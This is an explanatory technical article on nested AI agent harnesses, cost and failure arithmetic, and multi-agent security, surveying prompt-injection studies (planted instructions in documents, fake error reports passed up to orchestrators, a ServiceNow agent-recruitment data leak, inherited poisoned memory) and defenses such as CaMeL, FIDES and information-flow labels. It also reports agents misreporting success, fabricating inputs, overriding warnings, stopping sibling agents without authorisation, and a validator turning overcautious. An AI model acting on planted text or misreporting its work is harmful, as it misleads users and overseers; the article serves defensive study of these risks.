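| Terminal-Bench 1.1 (80 tasks) | 36 solved, $25.72 | 39 solved, $46.96 | 44 solved, $30.71 |
| SWE-bench Lite (300 tasks) | 171 solved, $102.12 | 172 solved, $161.82 | 168 solved, $86.57 |

SPELL roughly matched Codex CLI at a lower cost. At high effort, however, Codex CLI solved 185 of the SWE-bench tasks, while SPELL still solved 171. SPELL also did worse on LongBench v2, which tests question answering on long documents (61.0% against 67.5%), and much worse on AppWorld, which simulates everyday apps (42.1% against 63.2%).

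O'Connor attributes the lower cost at least partly to SPELL's tools for removing old material from the context. On Terminal-Bench, SPELL used 7 million tokens and Codex CLI used 51 million. This saving doesn't require nesting, and mini-swe-agent, which uses a plain loop, did better on Terminal-Bench for only $5 more. The comparison is somewhat unfair to SPELL, since no model has been trained in the language.

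The models almost never used SPELL to delegate. In 1,125 recorded runs on the two coding benchmarks, GPT-5.4 never called `!llm-self` directly and relied on functions such as `!call-now` to reach its next turn. Three runs asked another model for plain text, and one tried to contact a helper agent that didn't exist. O'Connor tried instructing the agent to delegate, without success. At medium effort, runs averaged seven to nine turns, so the chains were several levels deep, with only one call at each level.

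To test whether the models could delegate at all, O'Connor set GPT-5.4 three games with eight trials each. In the auction, the agent had to collect sealed bids from three self-calls and pick the highest. In the telephone game, it had to pass a sentence through eight self-calls, each of which reworded it. In twenty questions, it had to choose an animal and answer questions from self-calls that weren't told the answer. GPT-5.5 audited the programs and classed 8 auction trials, 4 telephone trials and 7 twenty-questions trials as following the intended pattern. Seven of the telephone trials returned a plausible report, so at least three of those reports came from chains that hadn't run as intended.

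A harder version had the agent start several helpers at once and exchange messages with them. GPT-5.4 succeeded in 9 of 24 trials, and in some auctions it made up the bids with self-calls instead of collecting them from the helpers. The newer GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded in 22 of 24, although in 13 of those it had to recover from errors or players strayed from the rules. Wide chains may therefore become more common as models improve, particularly if developers train them to delegate.

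### How executions and failures add up

Suppose each string makes b model calls, the harness executes every reply, and the chain ends at depth d. The number of strings that run, including the outer string, is

```
N = 1 + b + b² + … + b^d
```

With five calls per string and a depth of 3, there are 1 + 5 + 25 + 125 = 156 executions. Of these, 125 run at the deepest level, three model calls away from the initial string. With ten calls per string, the total is 1,111. With one call per string, as in most SPELL runs, each level adds only one execution.

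If each string independently has probability p of being harmful, the chance that a run of N strings contains at least one harmful string is 1 − (1 − p)^N. For p = 1% and 156 strings, this is 1 − 0.99^156, or about 79%. If a check stops nine in ten harmful strings before they run, the probability that any given string is harmful and gets through falls to 0.1%, and the chance of at least one getting through falls to about 14%. To bring that chance down to 1%, the check could miss only about one in 155 harmful strings.

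In practice, the strings in a chain are not independent. Dependence doesn't change the expected number of harmful strings, 156 × 1% = 1.56, but it can greatly change the chance of at least one. That chance is only 1% if all 156 strings go wrong together or not at all, and 100% if the failures are spread so evenly that every run has at least one.

Clustering is more likely, because the strings often come from the same model and depend on the same files. If one run in ten reads a misleading file, each string in such a run has a 10% chance of being harmful, and all other runs are safe, then an average of 1% of strings are still harmful. The chance that a run contains at least one harmful string is now about 10% rather than 79%, but an affected run contains about 16 of them.

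The check also becomes less useful in this example. It lowers the rate in affected runs from 10% to 1%, but each of those runs still has a 79% chance of trouble, so the overall chance falls only from 10% to about 8%. If the harmful strings in a run were all copies of one command, the check would stop all or none of them, and the overall chance would fall to 1%. A developer therefore can't work out the risk of a run from the check's average success rate alone.

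The rate may also differ between levels. A mistaken request at depth 1 can affect all 30 strings below it in the tree of 156, and failed attempts can lead to retries, which add strings. But a called model with a short, clear task may make fewer mistakes than one that handles the whole job.

### Caps on depth, turns and time

A depth cap limits d but does not limit b. For one set of search questions, Zhao and colleagues set LACUNA's cap at 128, though their best-scoring model needed only about six rounds per question. A program that made two calls at every level could in principle reach 2^129 − 1 executions, or about 7 × 10^38, within that cap. The effective limit was the 600 seconds they allowed for each question. For customer-service conversations, they also limited tool calls to 50 per turn and 500 in total.

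A turn limit has a similar gap when it applies to each agent separately. Quine's host program enforces a turn budget, a context limit and a timeout. In one of Ke's runs, an agent had eight turns to search 1,000 files for unusual content, too few to read them one after another. It used its first turn to look at the folders and its second to start 10 workers. Some of those started another 25 in total, so the run had 36 agents on three levels. If each of them also had eight turns, the run could have used 288.

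An administrator can also cap the memory and number of processes for a whole group of Quine agents. Ke notes that these caps limit the damage from a fork bomb, a program that keeps starting copies of itself. They don't directly limit spending, because an agent waiting for a remote model uses little memory or processor time while the provider's charges add up.

### Lending a budget

A shared budget limits the whole tree, whatever its shape. *L3M* (Eisenach, George and colleagues, 2026) describes a harness written in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs, that gives each agent a budget called fuel. Each model call uses one unit. An agent that starts a child must lend it fuel from its own supply, and the harness blocks any loan larger than what the parent has left. When the child retires, the loan returns to the parent.

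For one batch of loans from a parent p to children c₁ to cₙ, they proved that

```
limit(c₁) + … + limit(cₙ) + available(p, after the loans) ≤ limit(p)
```

Suppose a parent has a limit of 100 calls and has used 20, so 80 are available. It lends 40 to one child and 25 to another and keeps 15. These add up to 80, which is within the limit of 100. If the parent then asks for a third child with 20 calls, the harness refuses because the parent has only 15 left. The child with 40 calls can start children of its own, but only by lending them part of its 40.

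The tree of 156 strings could not finish within this budget of 100 model calls. If each call produces one string and each string independently has a 1% chance of being harmful, the budget also limits the chance of at least one harmful string to about 63%. That is still high, so a budget mainly limits cost and the size of an accident.

The proof covers a single batch of loans. Eisenach and colleagues say that extending it to a whole run requires a further proof about later loans and returns. This matters because repeated lending could exceed the original limit if a parent could get back calls that a retired child had already used. The user also has to set a limit, since only the provider's bill bounds a session without one. Fuel counts calls regardless of length, so a call with a very long prompt uses one unit, just as a short one does.

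### Long tasks and endless ones

It would be better to detect endless recursion before it starts, but no check on a program's text can do this in general. Suppose a checker could always determine whether a program finishes. A programmer could then write a program that runs the checker on its own text, loops forever if the checker predicts that it will finish, and stops if the checker predicts that it won't. The checker would be wrong either way, so it can't exist. This is the halting problem, which goes back to Alan Turing's work in 1936.

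Nested action strings add a more practical obstacle, because whether the chain continues depends on text that the called model hasn't written yet. When a LACUNA agent works as a ReAct loop, the tenth snippet of a search that is about to succeed can be identical to the tenth snippet of one that will never end. A checker could guarantee that the chain ends by accepting only restricted programs, such as those that loop over a finite list and make plain calls with a time limit. It would then have to reject any program in which a called model can start further calls.

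Harnesses therefore rely on caps, which can stop a legitimate task as easily as a runaway one. In O'Connor's games with several helpers, eight of GPT-5.4's trials reached the 900-second limit, and one of them had already completed a valid relay. The same limit failed to take effect in one batch of GPT-5.6 Sol's trials, where a telephone game meant for three helpers ran for 2,226 seconds, until it reached the recursion limit of 80.

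A cap interferes little with legitimate work if it is well above what that work needs. O'Connor allowed SPELL $5 per Terminal-Bench task, and the most expensive task cost $2.66. The right cap also depends on the model. In the study of trained recursive language models, 33% of the original Qwen3.8-27B's runs reached a cap of 40 turns, compared with 1% of RLM-27B's. That harness still accepted an answer from a model that had reached the cap, which wastes less work than ending the run with an error.

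Even a well-chosen cap only prevents further actions. If it stops the build-server agent halfway through a clean-up, the files already deleted stay deleted, and the agent may not have recorded which ones.

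## How mistakes and planted instructions pass along the chain

A cap on calls or time doesn't change what any single command does. The build-server agent makes only one model call, but that call can still lead it to delete the wrong files. The fault may come from the called model, the notes, another agent, or memory that a subagent inherited. The outer string can look the same in every case, so finding the cause requires tracing the text all the way to the shell.

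### A wrong command from an honest model

Suppose nobody has tampered with notes.txt, and the called model returns this command:

```
find /srv/builds -type f -mtime -30 -delete
```

The minus sign before the 30 selects files that changed within the last 30 days, so the shell deletes the recent builds and keeps the old ones. Another faulty version contains every part of the correct command in a different order:

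```
find /srv/builds -delete -type f -mtime +30
```

`find` works through its conditions from left to right, so here it deletes each item before checking its type or age. That includes the subfolders and, if the agent has permission to remove it, /srv/builds itself. Both commands are valid, and both can finish with exit status 0 and no output, as the correct one does.

The fault can also lie in the request. The called model receives one English sentence and the notes. If the user told the first agent earlier to keep all release builds, and the outer string leaves this out, the called model can write a command that fulfills the request but deletes those builds. A ReAct agent would have the user's instruction in its context when it read the command, so it could notice the conflict. In the nested version, the command goes to the shell without passing through the first agent's context.

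*On Understanding, Identifying, and Mitigating Vulnerabilities in Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) points out that mistakes at the execution stage change the state of the world, sometimes irreversibly, and that most studies don't examine attacks on this stage in depth. Mistakes that no attacker caused seem to have received even less attention. Developers who want to know how often these happen will probably have to measure it on their own tasks.

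### A command that fails halfway

Suppose the called model adds a backup before the deletion:

```
tar -czf /srv/archive/builds.tar.gz /srv/builds ; find /srv/builds -type f -mtime +30 -delete
```

The server needs a clean-up because its disk is nearly full, so `tar` may run out of space partway through. The shell runs the command after a semicolon even if the one before it failed, so `find` then deletes the only complete copies of the old files. The shell reports the exit status of the last command, `find`, so the outer program receives a 0. The only sign of the failure is an error message from `tar`, which the agent sees only if `run` returns it.

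With `&&` in place of the semicolon, the shell would skip the deletion if `tar` failed. But the unfinished archive would still take up the last of the disk space, and builds that had been working might start to fail. As with the repeated email in SPELL, a harness that requests a new command after an error doesn't undo what the old one already did, so a second attempt would start with the disk full.

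A command can also go wrong when something changes between a check and the action that relies on it. Cai, Zhang and Hei (2026), in *When Child Inherits*, demonstrated this with OpenClaw, a popular open-source agent framework. Their main agent read a shared file, found the word SAFE and recorded the file as verified. Meanwhile, a subagent overwrote the file with COMPROMISED. The file was still recorded as verified at the end, and neither agent learned of the other's change.

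On the build server, the first agent might list the folders that no project uses and then call a second model to write a command that deletes them. If a build job starts using one of the folders while the second model is still writing the command, the command will delete a folder that is in use. Programmers call this a race condition, and a slow model call leaves more time for it to happen.

Cai and colleagues propose that the framework record every change in a shared log. An agent's result would count as stale if the log showed a later change to something the agent had read. They explain how the log would have caught their example but don't report testing it. A shell command such as `find` changes files without using the framework's file functions, so the log would presumably miss its effects unless the framework also watched the file system.

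### Outside text that shapes the command

Now suppose a contractor adds a sentence to notes.txt to make the called model target a folder the company still needs. The functions in the outer string do the same thing every time, so the only uncertainty is whether the model follows the sentence.

Schwarz (2025), in *Unvalidated Trust*, studied this uncertain step but not the execution that would follow it. Schwarz sent text to GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp and the small local model Phi-3-mini, usually with 50 or 100 trials per model in each experiment, and catalogued 41 risk patterns, some of them purely conceptual. One measure counted the responses in which a model went beyond interpreting a text and wrote code or a concrete plan for a sensitive purpose. Schwarz found that inputs without an explicit command often led to such responses.

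The models had no tools, and Schwarz executed none of their output. The study is therefore evidence that a model can turn data into code, but it doesn't measure how often this causes damage. In `run(ask(...))`, by contrast, the harness executes the model's output.

In *The Dark Side of LLMs*, Lupinacci, Pironti and colleagues (2025) let agents run commands on a virtual machine. They hid an instruction in a document that an agent could search, then asked the agent an ordinary question. Of 18 models, 15 ran the planted program at least once and still answered the question correctly, so a user who looked only at the answer would not have noticed the attack.

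The test counted a model as vulnerable if it ran the program at least once in up to 18 attempts, made up of six versions of the instruction with up to three runs each. Over all 18 attempts, a model with a 10% chance of running the program each time would count as vulnerable about 85% of the time (1 − 0.9^18). The result shows that most of the models, which date from 2024 and 2025, could be made to run the program, but it doesn't give a success rate per attempt.

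The planted material can also be a program. In a case from *Trust the Brand, Lose Control* (2026), a user asked an OpenClaw agent to free up disk space with an installed cache-cleaning script, which contained hidden destructive commands. The agent listed the files in the script's folder but didn't open the script, then delegated the job to a subagent. The agent's list showed the subagent as a frontier model, but it was the weaker Minimax-M2.5. The subagent read the script, ran it in what the script presented as a safe mode, and reported that it had recovered 476 MB. The first agent accepted the report without checking further.

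### The confused deputy

Norm Hardy described a related problem in 1988. A compiler had permission to write to a system folder, where it recorded usage statistics. A user without that permission told the compiler to write its debugging output to the system's billing file, and the compiler overwrote the billing records. Hardy called the compiler a confused deputy, meaning a program that uses its legitimate authority on behalf of someone who lacks it.

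Suppose the company splits the build-server job between two agents. The first reads the notes and has no shell. The second has a shell and takes requests from the first. If the second agent runs whatever the first one requests, anyone who can write to notes.txt may be able to use its shell, even though the agent that reads the untrusted text can't delete anything itself.

Many multi-agent systems work roughly this way. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) describes hierarchies in which subagents execute instructions from an orchestrator (an agent that assigns work to others) without independently verifying them. A compromised agent can also pass planted instructions up the hierarchy or across to other agents in its normal output, so the attacker doesn't need access to the channel between them.

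Triedman, Jha and Shmatikov (2025), in *Multi-Agent Systems Execute Arbitrary Malicious Code*, measured how planted instructions pass up the chain in three open-source frameworks, AutoGen, CrewAI and MetaGPT. A user asked the system to look at a web page or file whose contents imitated an error report. The agent that read it passed the report to the orchestrator, which treated it as information about the job's state and sent the attacker's file to an agent that could run code. The researchers replaced the final execution with a harmless marker so they could count successes.

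The table gives the percentage of trials in which a malicious web page got the system to run the attacker's code. Each figure comes from 60 trials, with ten repetitions for each combination of two user requests and three kinds of false error.

| Framework and coordination method | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini | Gemini 1.5 Pro | Gemini 1.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoGen, Magentic-One | 58 | 88 | 88 | 33 |
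| AutoGen, Selector | 65 | 98 | 78 | 38 |
| AutoGen, fixed order | 73 | 100 | 73 | 60 |
| Crew AI | 62 | 43 | not tested | not tested |
| MetaGPT | 90 | 88 | 14 | 2 |

Triedman and colleagues report averages of 45% to 64% for the five rows, but the plain means of the figures in those rows run from about 49% to 77%. Either way, the combination of framework and model made a large difference. MetaGPT with GPT-4o ran the code in 90% of trials when it came from the web, but in only 8% when it was in a local file.

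Older prompt-injection templates almost never worked on the same systems. GPT-4o never ran malicious code when a user asked for it directly, and it refused 72% of such requests. But it ran the code in most trials when the request arrived as another agent's status report. Testing whether a model refuses harmful requests can therefore reveal little about how secure the system around it is.

In some runs, one agent's warning did not stop another from going ahead. In several Crew AI experiments, the coding agent recognised the code as malicious and wrote warnings in it, but reported success to the orchestrator, which then ordered the code to run. In an AutoGen experiment, one agent refused to write harmful code, another wrote some with a comment advising against running it, and a third ran it. Without receiving a malicious request, one system described a harmless file, then explored the folder,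 found one of the researchers' attack files and executed it.

The models in that study were already being replaced when it appeared in March 2025. The closest later test is a July 2025 experiment by Lupinacci and colleagues, which used newer models and a different framework. In the two-agent version, one agent read the planted document and passed the command to a second agent to run. All 18 models ran it at least once, including three that had resisted when the instruction came from the user, a document or both.

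Lupinacci and colleagues conclude that models trust other agents more than they trust people. That may be right, but the experiment changed more than the sender. The second agent's only job was to execute the instructions it received, and it received the bare command without the surrounding text that might have made the command look suspicious. Testing whether the sender matters would require sending the same bare command to the same agent from a user.

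#### Agents that recruit each other

In November 2025, AppOmni, a company that sells security monitoring, reported an example in a commercial product. Its researcher Aaron Costello tested Now Assist, the agent system of the business-software company ServiceNow. Costello created an account that could submit support tickets but not read other people's, and put instructions in a ticket's description. When an administrator asked an agent to process the ticket, the agent couldn't carry out the instructions, so the system found another agent that could edit records. The second agent copied the text of a restricted ticket into Costello's, where the low-privilege account could read it.

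The ticket's text led one agent to request help, and the request led the second agent to write tool calls, which are inner strings. Both agents ran with the administrator's permissions, because Now Assist agents normally run with the permissions of whoever starts the interaction. In other tests, Costello got an agent to give a user the administrator role. ServiceNow's protection against prompt injection was on throughout.

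Three default settings made this possible. The underlying model supported agents finding one another, agents on the same channel automatically joined one team, and each published agent was visible to the rest. The attack also required tools that ran without a person's approval.

According to both AppOmni and The Hacker News, ServiceNow replied that the behaviour was intended, and it clarified its documentation. The reply is partly fair, because the product is supposed to let agents find help. But the administrator wanted a ticket processed and had not asked for a restricted record to be copied. Because ServiceNow considers the behaviour intended, customers have to change their settings instead of waiting for a patch. AppOmni doesn't give a success rate, so its finding shows only that the attack was possible.

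#### A deceived reviewer and an executed action

An agent can be deceived without any harmful action following. In *Trust propagation and structural containment in Multi-agent LLM pipelines*, Safin, Zisad and colleagues (2026) measured deception and harmful actions separately. Their system had a supervisor, a researcher, a validator that approved or rejected each action, and an executor that could change a database of emails. They ran it with Gemma 4 31B on 36 safe and 24 unsafe tasks, three times each.

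In one attack, Safin and colleagues replaced the validator with a routine that forged approvals. Without further checks, 100% of the unsafe actions went ahead. They call this memory poisoning, but the result shows only that the executor acted on any approval it received. It doesn't measure how easily poisoned memory deceives a model, because the routine didn't query one. When the executor also compared each action with a separate list of permitted actions, none of the unsafe actions went ahead, even though the validator was still forging approvals. Signing the approvals didn't help on its own, because the attacker in this test had the signing key.

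In the other attack, the researcher agent retrieved a document that contained a false approval. No unsafe action went ahead, even without the extra checks, but the validator became overcautious and rejected 59% of the safe tasks. If this had happened on the build server, the planted text would have blocked a legitimate clean-up while the disk kept filling.

Safin and colleagues then added a model call that removed such claims before the validator saw them. With the extra checks on, the share of safe tasks that the validator rejected fell from 49% to 7%. But the share of unsafe tasks it approved rose from zero to about 4%, and the list of permitted actions had to stop those. Safin and colleagues acknowledge that the false approval was conspicuous, so a subtler one might have worked better. Their results are still a useful correction to studies that treat a deceived agent and a harmful action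 as the same event.

### A subagent that inherits poisoned memory

Planted text can reach a subagent in a message, as in the paths so far, or in a copy of its parent's memory. Suppose the first agent reads notes.txt in the morning, and the planted sentence stays in its conversation. In the afternoon, it starts a subagent with a harmless request to clean a different folder. If the framework copies the first agent's conversation into the subagent, the subagent also receives the planted sentence, even though nobody sent it the notes.

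Cai and colleagues describe this with a simple rule. Let m(a) be the memory of a parent a, and m(b) that of its child b. The child's memory should stay within the limit that the developer chose:

```
m(b) ⊆ m(a)             if the child should inherit everything
m(b) ⊆ selected part    if it should inherit a selection
m(b) = ∅                if it should inherit nothing
```

They found that OpenClaw gave long-lived subagents the parent's whole memory regardless of the task, so m(b) = m(a). Any text planted in the first agent's memory then reaches every long-lived descendant. In the earlier example with 156 strings, harmful strings would therefore cluster in the affected runs.

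To demonstrate the copying, the researchers told a main agent to read out a certain file whenever a keyword appeared. They then started a subagent to tell jokes about history. When they gave it the keyword, it read out the file. The demonstration shows that rules pass to subagents, but it doesn't measure how often a subagent would obey a malicious rule, since this one was harmless and came from the user.

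Copying memory is one of four classes of flaw in their analysis. A second is the race described above, which also affects corrections. If the parent finds the planted sentence and removes it, a child that started earlier keeps its copy. Similarly, if a user tells the first agent to keep a folder, the instruction may not reach a subagent that is already deleting it.

The third class is excessive access. By default, OpenClaw's subagents could use every tool the framework exposed except four for managing sessions. Cai and colleagues had switched on command-line access, and a subagent ran a program disguised as an audio file and set it to start at each login. The fourth class is the power to stop other agents. One subagent that reported Bitcoin prices stopped another when told to, although their shared parent hadn't authorised it. On the build server, a poisoned subagent could stop a sibling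 that was making backups.

A subagent should also reach only the resources its role requires, and an agent should be able to stop only its own children unless it is the main agent. The core behaviours also appeared with five other models, including GPT-5.2-Codex, which supports the researchers' view that the framework is at fault. Two other frameworks, Hermes and Agent Zero, start subagents from a prepared prompt instead of a full copy, so planted text spreads only if the parent includes it in that prompt. The same choice exists in LLMbda programs, where `fork` keeps the conversation and `clear` empties it.

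Besides the change log, Cai and colleagues propose a registry that fixes each subagent's permissions when it starts. The framework would check every tool call against the registry, and a parent couldn't grant a permission it lacked. They also propose dividing memory into labelled segments and copying to each child only the segments that suit its role, an approach that depends on accurate labels. They argue from their model that these measures would restore the rules, but they haven't measured how well the measures work. The registry would stop a joke-telling subagent from using the shell, but it would offer less protection against a clean-up subagent, which needs permission to delete files and could delete the wrong ones.

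### Is this ordinary code injection?

A security engineer could reasonably object that all this is code injection with a language model in the middle. *Mitigating Taint-Style Vulnerabilities in MCP Servers via Security-Aware Tool Descriptions* (2026) treats model output as a new source of untrusted input for existing software. Agent frameworks also contain many conventional bugs. *Local LLM Agents as Vulnerable Runtimes* (2026) draws on 446 security advisories about OpenClaw's source code alone.

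A flaw in Semantic Kernel, Microsoft's open-source framework for building agents, fits the classical pattern almost exactly. Microsoft (2026) describes it with a hotel-search agent. The user asks for hotels in Paris, the model calls a search tool with the city's name, and the framework puts the name into a line of Python:

```
lambda x: x.city == 'Paris'
```

The framework then ran this line with `eval` without first cleaning the city name, so a planted instruction could get the model to supply a "city" that continued as code. MITRE's *Microsoft Semantic Kernel InMemoryVectorStore filter functionality vulnerable to remote code execution* (2026), the flaw's public record, gives it the maximum severity score of 10.

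The framework checked the line before running it. It accepted only a single expression of this form, rejected a list of dangerous names and removed Python's built-in functions. Microsoft's researchers got around these checks because the list of names was incomplete. The repaired version, 1.39.4, relies mainly on a list of what the line may contain, including kinds of expression and functions. Microsoft compares such flaws to those from the early days of web applications, when developers passed untrusted input straight into database queries.

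The comparison works because a city name was supposed to be data, not code. The developer had written the program and left a gap for a value, as in a parameterised SQL query. Escaping marks special characters so that an interpreter treats them as plain text, and it would have kept the name inside its quotation marks.

An older flaw in LangChain, another framework for language-model applications, was publicly recorded as CVE-2023-29374 in April 2023. LangChain's calculator asked a model to turn a maths question into Python and ran the reply with `exec`, so a planted instruction could make the model write other Python code instead of a sum. Unlike in the previous flaw, the whole reply was supposed to be code, so there was no gap to protect. A calculator can use an evaluator that accepts only arithmetic, but the build-server agent needs a language that can delete files.

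Escaping the whole reply would disable the agent. If the harness put quotation marks around the `find` command, the shell would receive this:

```
'find /srv/builds -type f -mtime +30 -delete'
```

If the harness escaped the model's entire command, the shell would look for a single program with that whole name and fail to find one, so useful commands would fail along with harmful ones. Escaping is still worthwhile when the harness writes the command and the model supplies only a folder name, because the quotation marks keep the name from becoming a second command.

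Escaping the notes before they enter the prompt does not help much either. Microsoft (2024) made Semantic Kernel encode function output by default when inserting it into a prompt. Encoding can stop a note from imitating the prompt's formatting, but the called model still reads the note and may follow it by writing a well-formed command.

David C therefore prefers to think of prompt injection as a confused-deputy problem in which the deputy is "inherently confusable". In Hardy's case, a programmer could change the compiler to use the user's permissions for the user's files. No comparable change makes a language model reliably distinguish the user's instructions from those someone else wrote in the notes. Developers can still limit what the deputy can do, a classical security measure that carries over well to language models.

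The injection view also leaves out mistakes that happen without an attacker. Its remedies concern where text came from, but the command with `-mtime -30` came from a model that had read only notes with no planted instructions, so it would pass any check on where text came from.

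## Keeping untrusted text from steering later actions

Checking where text came from can still stop much of what a contractor might plant in notes.txt. It is also the earliest check available, because the harness can control which text the model reads, and which actions may use its reply, before the model writes any inner string.

### The two-model pattern

*The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants* (Willison, 2023) proposed splitting an assistant into two models. A privileged model takes the user's request, plans the work and calls the tools, but never reads untrusted text. A quarantined model reads the untrusted text and has no tools. An ordinary program, the controller, passes values between them under names such as `$VAR1`.

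To summarise an email, the privileged model sends the controller a request to fetch it, and the controller stores the text as `$VAR1`. The privileged model then requests a summary of `$VAR1`. The controller puts the email's text into the quarantined model's prompt, stores the reply as `$VAR2`, and displays it to the user when the privileged model requests that. The privileged model receives only the two variable names, so an instruction in the email never enters its prompt. Willison allowed one exception, for when the quarantined model sorts text into a fixed set of categories. The controller can then check that the reply is one of those categories and pass it on to the privileged model.

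The pattern protects the plan but not the values in it. Suppose a user asks an assistant to send Bob a document, and Bob's address is in some meeting notes. The quarantined model has to extract the address, so a sentence planted in the notes can make it return the attacker's address instead. The assistant makes the same tool calls as before, but the document goes to the wrong person. Researchers at Google DeepMind pointed out this flaw and designed a system called CaMeL to deal with it (Willison, 2025, *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*).

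CaMeL's privileged model writes its whole plan as a program in a restricted form of Python. A plan to email Bob might look like this:

```
email = get_last_email()
address = query_quarantined_llm("Find Bob's address in [email]",
                                output_schema=EmailStr)
send_email(recipient=address, subject="Meeting tomorrow", body="...")
```

A special interpreter runs the program and records which values each variable came from. Since `address` came from `email`, which an outsider may have written, a policy can require the interpreter to check `address` against known contacts or ask the user before it runs `send_email`.

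### When a tool executes the reply

A sentence planted in `notes.txt` can change the command that `run` passes to the shell, even when the build-server agent's outer string, `run(ask(..., read("notes.txt")))`, runs exactly as written. This can happen even though the string resembles a two-model plan, since the first agent wrote it without reading the notes and the called model has no tools of its own.

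The two-model pattern depends on treating the quarantined model's reply as data. If a tool executes the reply, the quarantined model can in effect do anything that tool can do. Garby and colleagues saw this when they ran CaMeL with its policy checks off. One task told the agent to read a file and follow its instructions precisely. The planner wrote a program that matched each instruction in the file to a tool, and in two runs the program turned an attacker's text in the file into tool calls.

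When policy checks are on, `run` can require a trusted argument. The harness then refuses every command that the called model writes after reading the notes, including the correct `find` command. To allow correct commands, a system has to track trust in finer detail and relax the rule in a controlled way.

### Labels and sinks

Information-flow control gives every value a label and carries the label through the computation. The simplest labels for integrity are trusted (T) and untrusted (U), and the simplest for confidentiality are public and secret. When a value depends on several inputs, its label is the join of theirs, written ⊔, which is the least restrictive label that covers them all:

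```
T ⊔ T = T        public ⊔ public = public
T ⊔ U = U        public ⊔ secret = secret
```

A label can also be a set of people. If Ana and Ben may read one document, and Ben and Carla may read another, only Ben may read a summary of both. For integrity, the label lists everyone who could have influenced the text. If those same pairs could edit the documents, the summary's label includes all three people.

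A sink is an operation that checks labels before it acts. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes two basic policies for FIDES, a Microsoft agent built on labels. FIDES makes a consequential tool call only if the choice of tool and its arguments are trusted, and it sends data out only if every recipient may read it. In the build-server example, the request has label T and the notes have label U, so the reply has label T ⊔ U = U, and `run` rejects it.

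A policy can restrict some arguments more than others. FIDES can require a trusted recipient for a message while accepting an untrusted body, so an agent can forward a web summary to the user's manager. This doesn't help with `run`, because its only argument is the command itself.

In an ordinary agent loop, one untrusted tool result makes the whole conversation untrusted, and therefore every later action. FIDES avoids this by putting such a result in a variable and showing the planner only the variable's name. The planner can have a quarantined model answer a question about the variable's contents, and the answer's label also records its type. A policy can then accept a yes-or-no answer from an untrusted email but reject free text from the same email.

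Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated tasks with planted instructions. The table gives the percentage of tasks each agent completed with GPT-4o when there was no attack.

| Agent | Workspace | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary loop, no policy | 75.0 | 70.0 | 98.8 | 93.3 |
| Ordinary loop, with policy | 37.0 | 73.0 | 37.5 | 20.0 |
| FIDES, with policy | 59.0 | 41.0 | 52.5 | 47.6 |

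Manual review found 152 successful attacks on the ordinary loop without a policy, 21 on FIDES without one, and none on any agent with one. Hiding results in variables recovered some, but not all, of the work that the policy had blocked. The stronger model o1 used the variables better and raised FIDES's travel score to 68%. The test didn't include typed answers, so it doesn't show how well those work.

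### A leak through a branch not taken

Information can also pass through a program's decisions, without any value being copied. Security researchers call this an implicit flow. FIDES ignores such flows on purpose, because Costa and colleagues judged that blocking them would rule out nearly every public action after an agent had read a secret. CaMeL does try to track them, but Garby and colleagues found a gap, which a program like this one illustrates:

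```
rich = True
tmp = True
if balance > threshold:
    tmp = False
if tmp:
    rich = False
if rich:
    send_email(outsider, "rich")
```

Only `balance` is secret. If the balance is high, the first branch sets `tmp` to False and the interpreter marks `tmp` as secret. The second branch then doesn't run, so `rich` is still True and still public, and the email goes out. If the balance is low, `tmp` stays True, `rich` becomes False, and no email goes out. The outsider learns whether the balance is high, even though every label check passed. An interpreter that tracks only the lines that run can't mark a variable that a skipped line would have set. J. S. Fenton described this kind of leak in 1974.

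The same trick can get around trust labels. If the first test checked a sentence in notes.txt and the last line deleted files, a contractor could use that sentence to control whether the deletion happened, and `rich` would still count as trusted.

Garby and colleagues found a second gap in the code around CaMeL's interpreter. CaMeL runs the interpreter inside an ordinary Python loop that retries after a failure. Whether a policy blocks an attempt can depend on a secret, and nothing outside the interpreter tracks this dependence. A program could therefore extract a long secret one bit at a time through repeated attempts.

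### LLMbda's noninterference theorem

Garby and colleagues' LLMbda closes the first gap by stopping a program before it changes a public conversation inside a branch that depends on a secret. It closes the second by putting the retry loop inside the language, where labels also apply to error messages.

Their main theorem is about noninterference, the property that some inputs have no effect on some outputs. If the inputs to two runs of a program differ only in values that an observer isn't entitled to see, the theorem guarantees that the observer can't tell the runs apart by their results, with one exception involving runs that don't finish. For integrity, this means that an attacker can't affect the trusted part of the result by changing the untrusted text. Because a model's replies are random, the theorem is about the probabilities of results, not single outcomes.

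The exception is what makes the theorem "termination-insensitive". Untrusted text may influence whether a run finishes, and a run that fails a label check counts as unfinished. Garby and colleagues also bound how much this can reveal. If d₁ and d₂ are the probabilities that the two runs don't finish, and Δ is the statistical distance between their visible results (half the sum of the differences in probability), then

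```
Δ ≤ (d₁ + d₂) / 2
```

If one run fails to finish 10% of the time and the other 20%, their visible results can differ by at most 0.15. If both runs always finish, their visible results can't differ. A note planted on the build server could therefore prevent a clean-up, but it couldn't turn the clean-up into a different trusted action.

The theorem also covers code that a model generates during the run, which matters most for nested action strings. A reply runs under its conversation's label, so if the conversation included the notes, any sink that requires T rejects whatever the reply's code computes. The proof assumes nothing about the parser, so it still holds if an attacker finds text that parses into unexpected code. FIDES has a comparable theorem only for one fixed agent loop, and CaMeL has none. Garby and colleagues checked their proofs in Lean, and the proofs cover the same interpreter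 that calls the model.

The guarantee still depends on the developer, who must label each source correctly and put a check at every sink. It also assumes that all tools and data are part of the LLMbda program, which a real shell is not. If `run` accepted a shell command, the interpreter could not track what the command did, and any file the command wrote would need a new label when the agent next read it.

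### Endorsement

Strict noninterference would prevent an agent from paying a bill the user asked it to pay, because the account number comes from an outside file. LLMbda therefore has an `endorse` operation that relabels an untrusted value as trusted. A second theorem shows that endorsement affects only integrity. Secrets can still reach public results only through whether a run finishes, no matter which untrusted inputs the attacker chooses or what the program endorses.

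Code that runs under an untrusted label can contain `endorse`, but it has no effect there because its result is never more trusted than the code around it. An earlier endorsement can undo this protection. If a trusted program endorses the contents of notes.txt and then has a model generate code from them, that code runs as trusted, and its own endorsements take effect.

Garby and colleagues suggest two restrictions. One wrapper marks every endorsed value and refuses to endorse it again, which prevents chains of endorsements. The other endorses only values from a fixed list, such as the categories of an email. They have not yet proved exactly what either wrapper guarantees.

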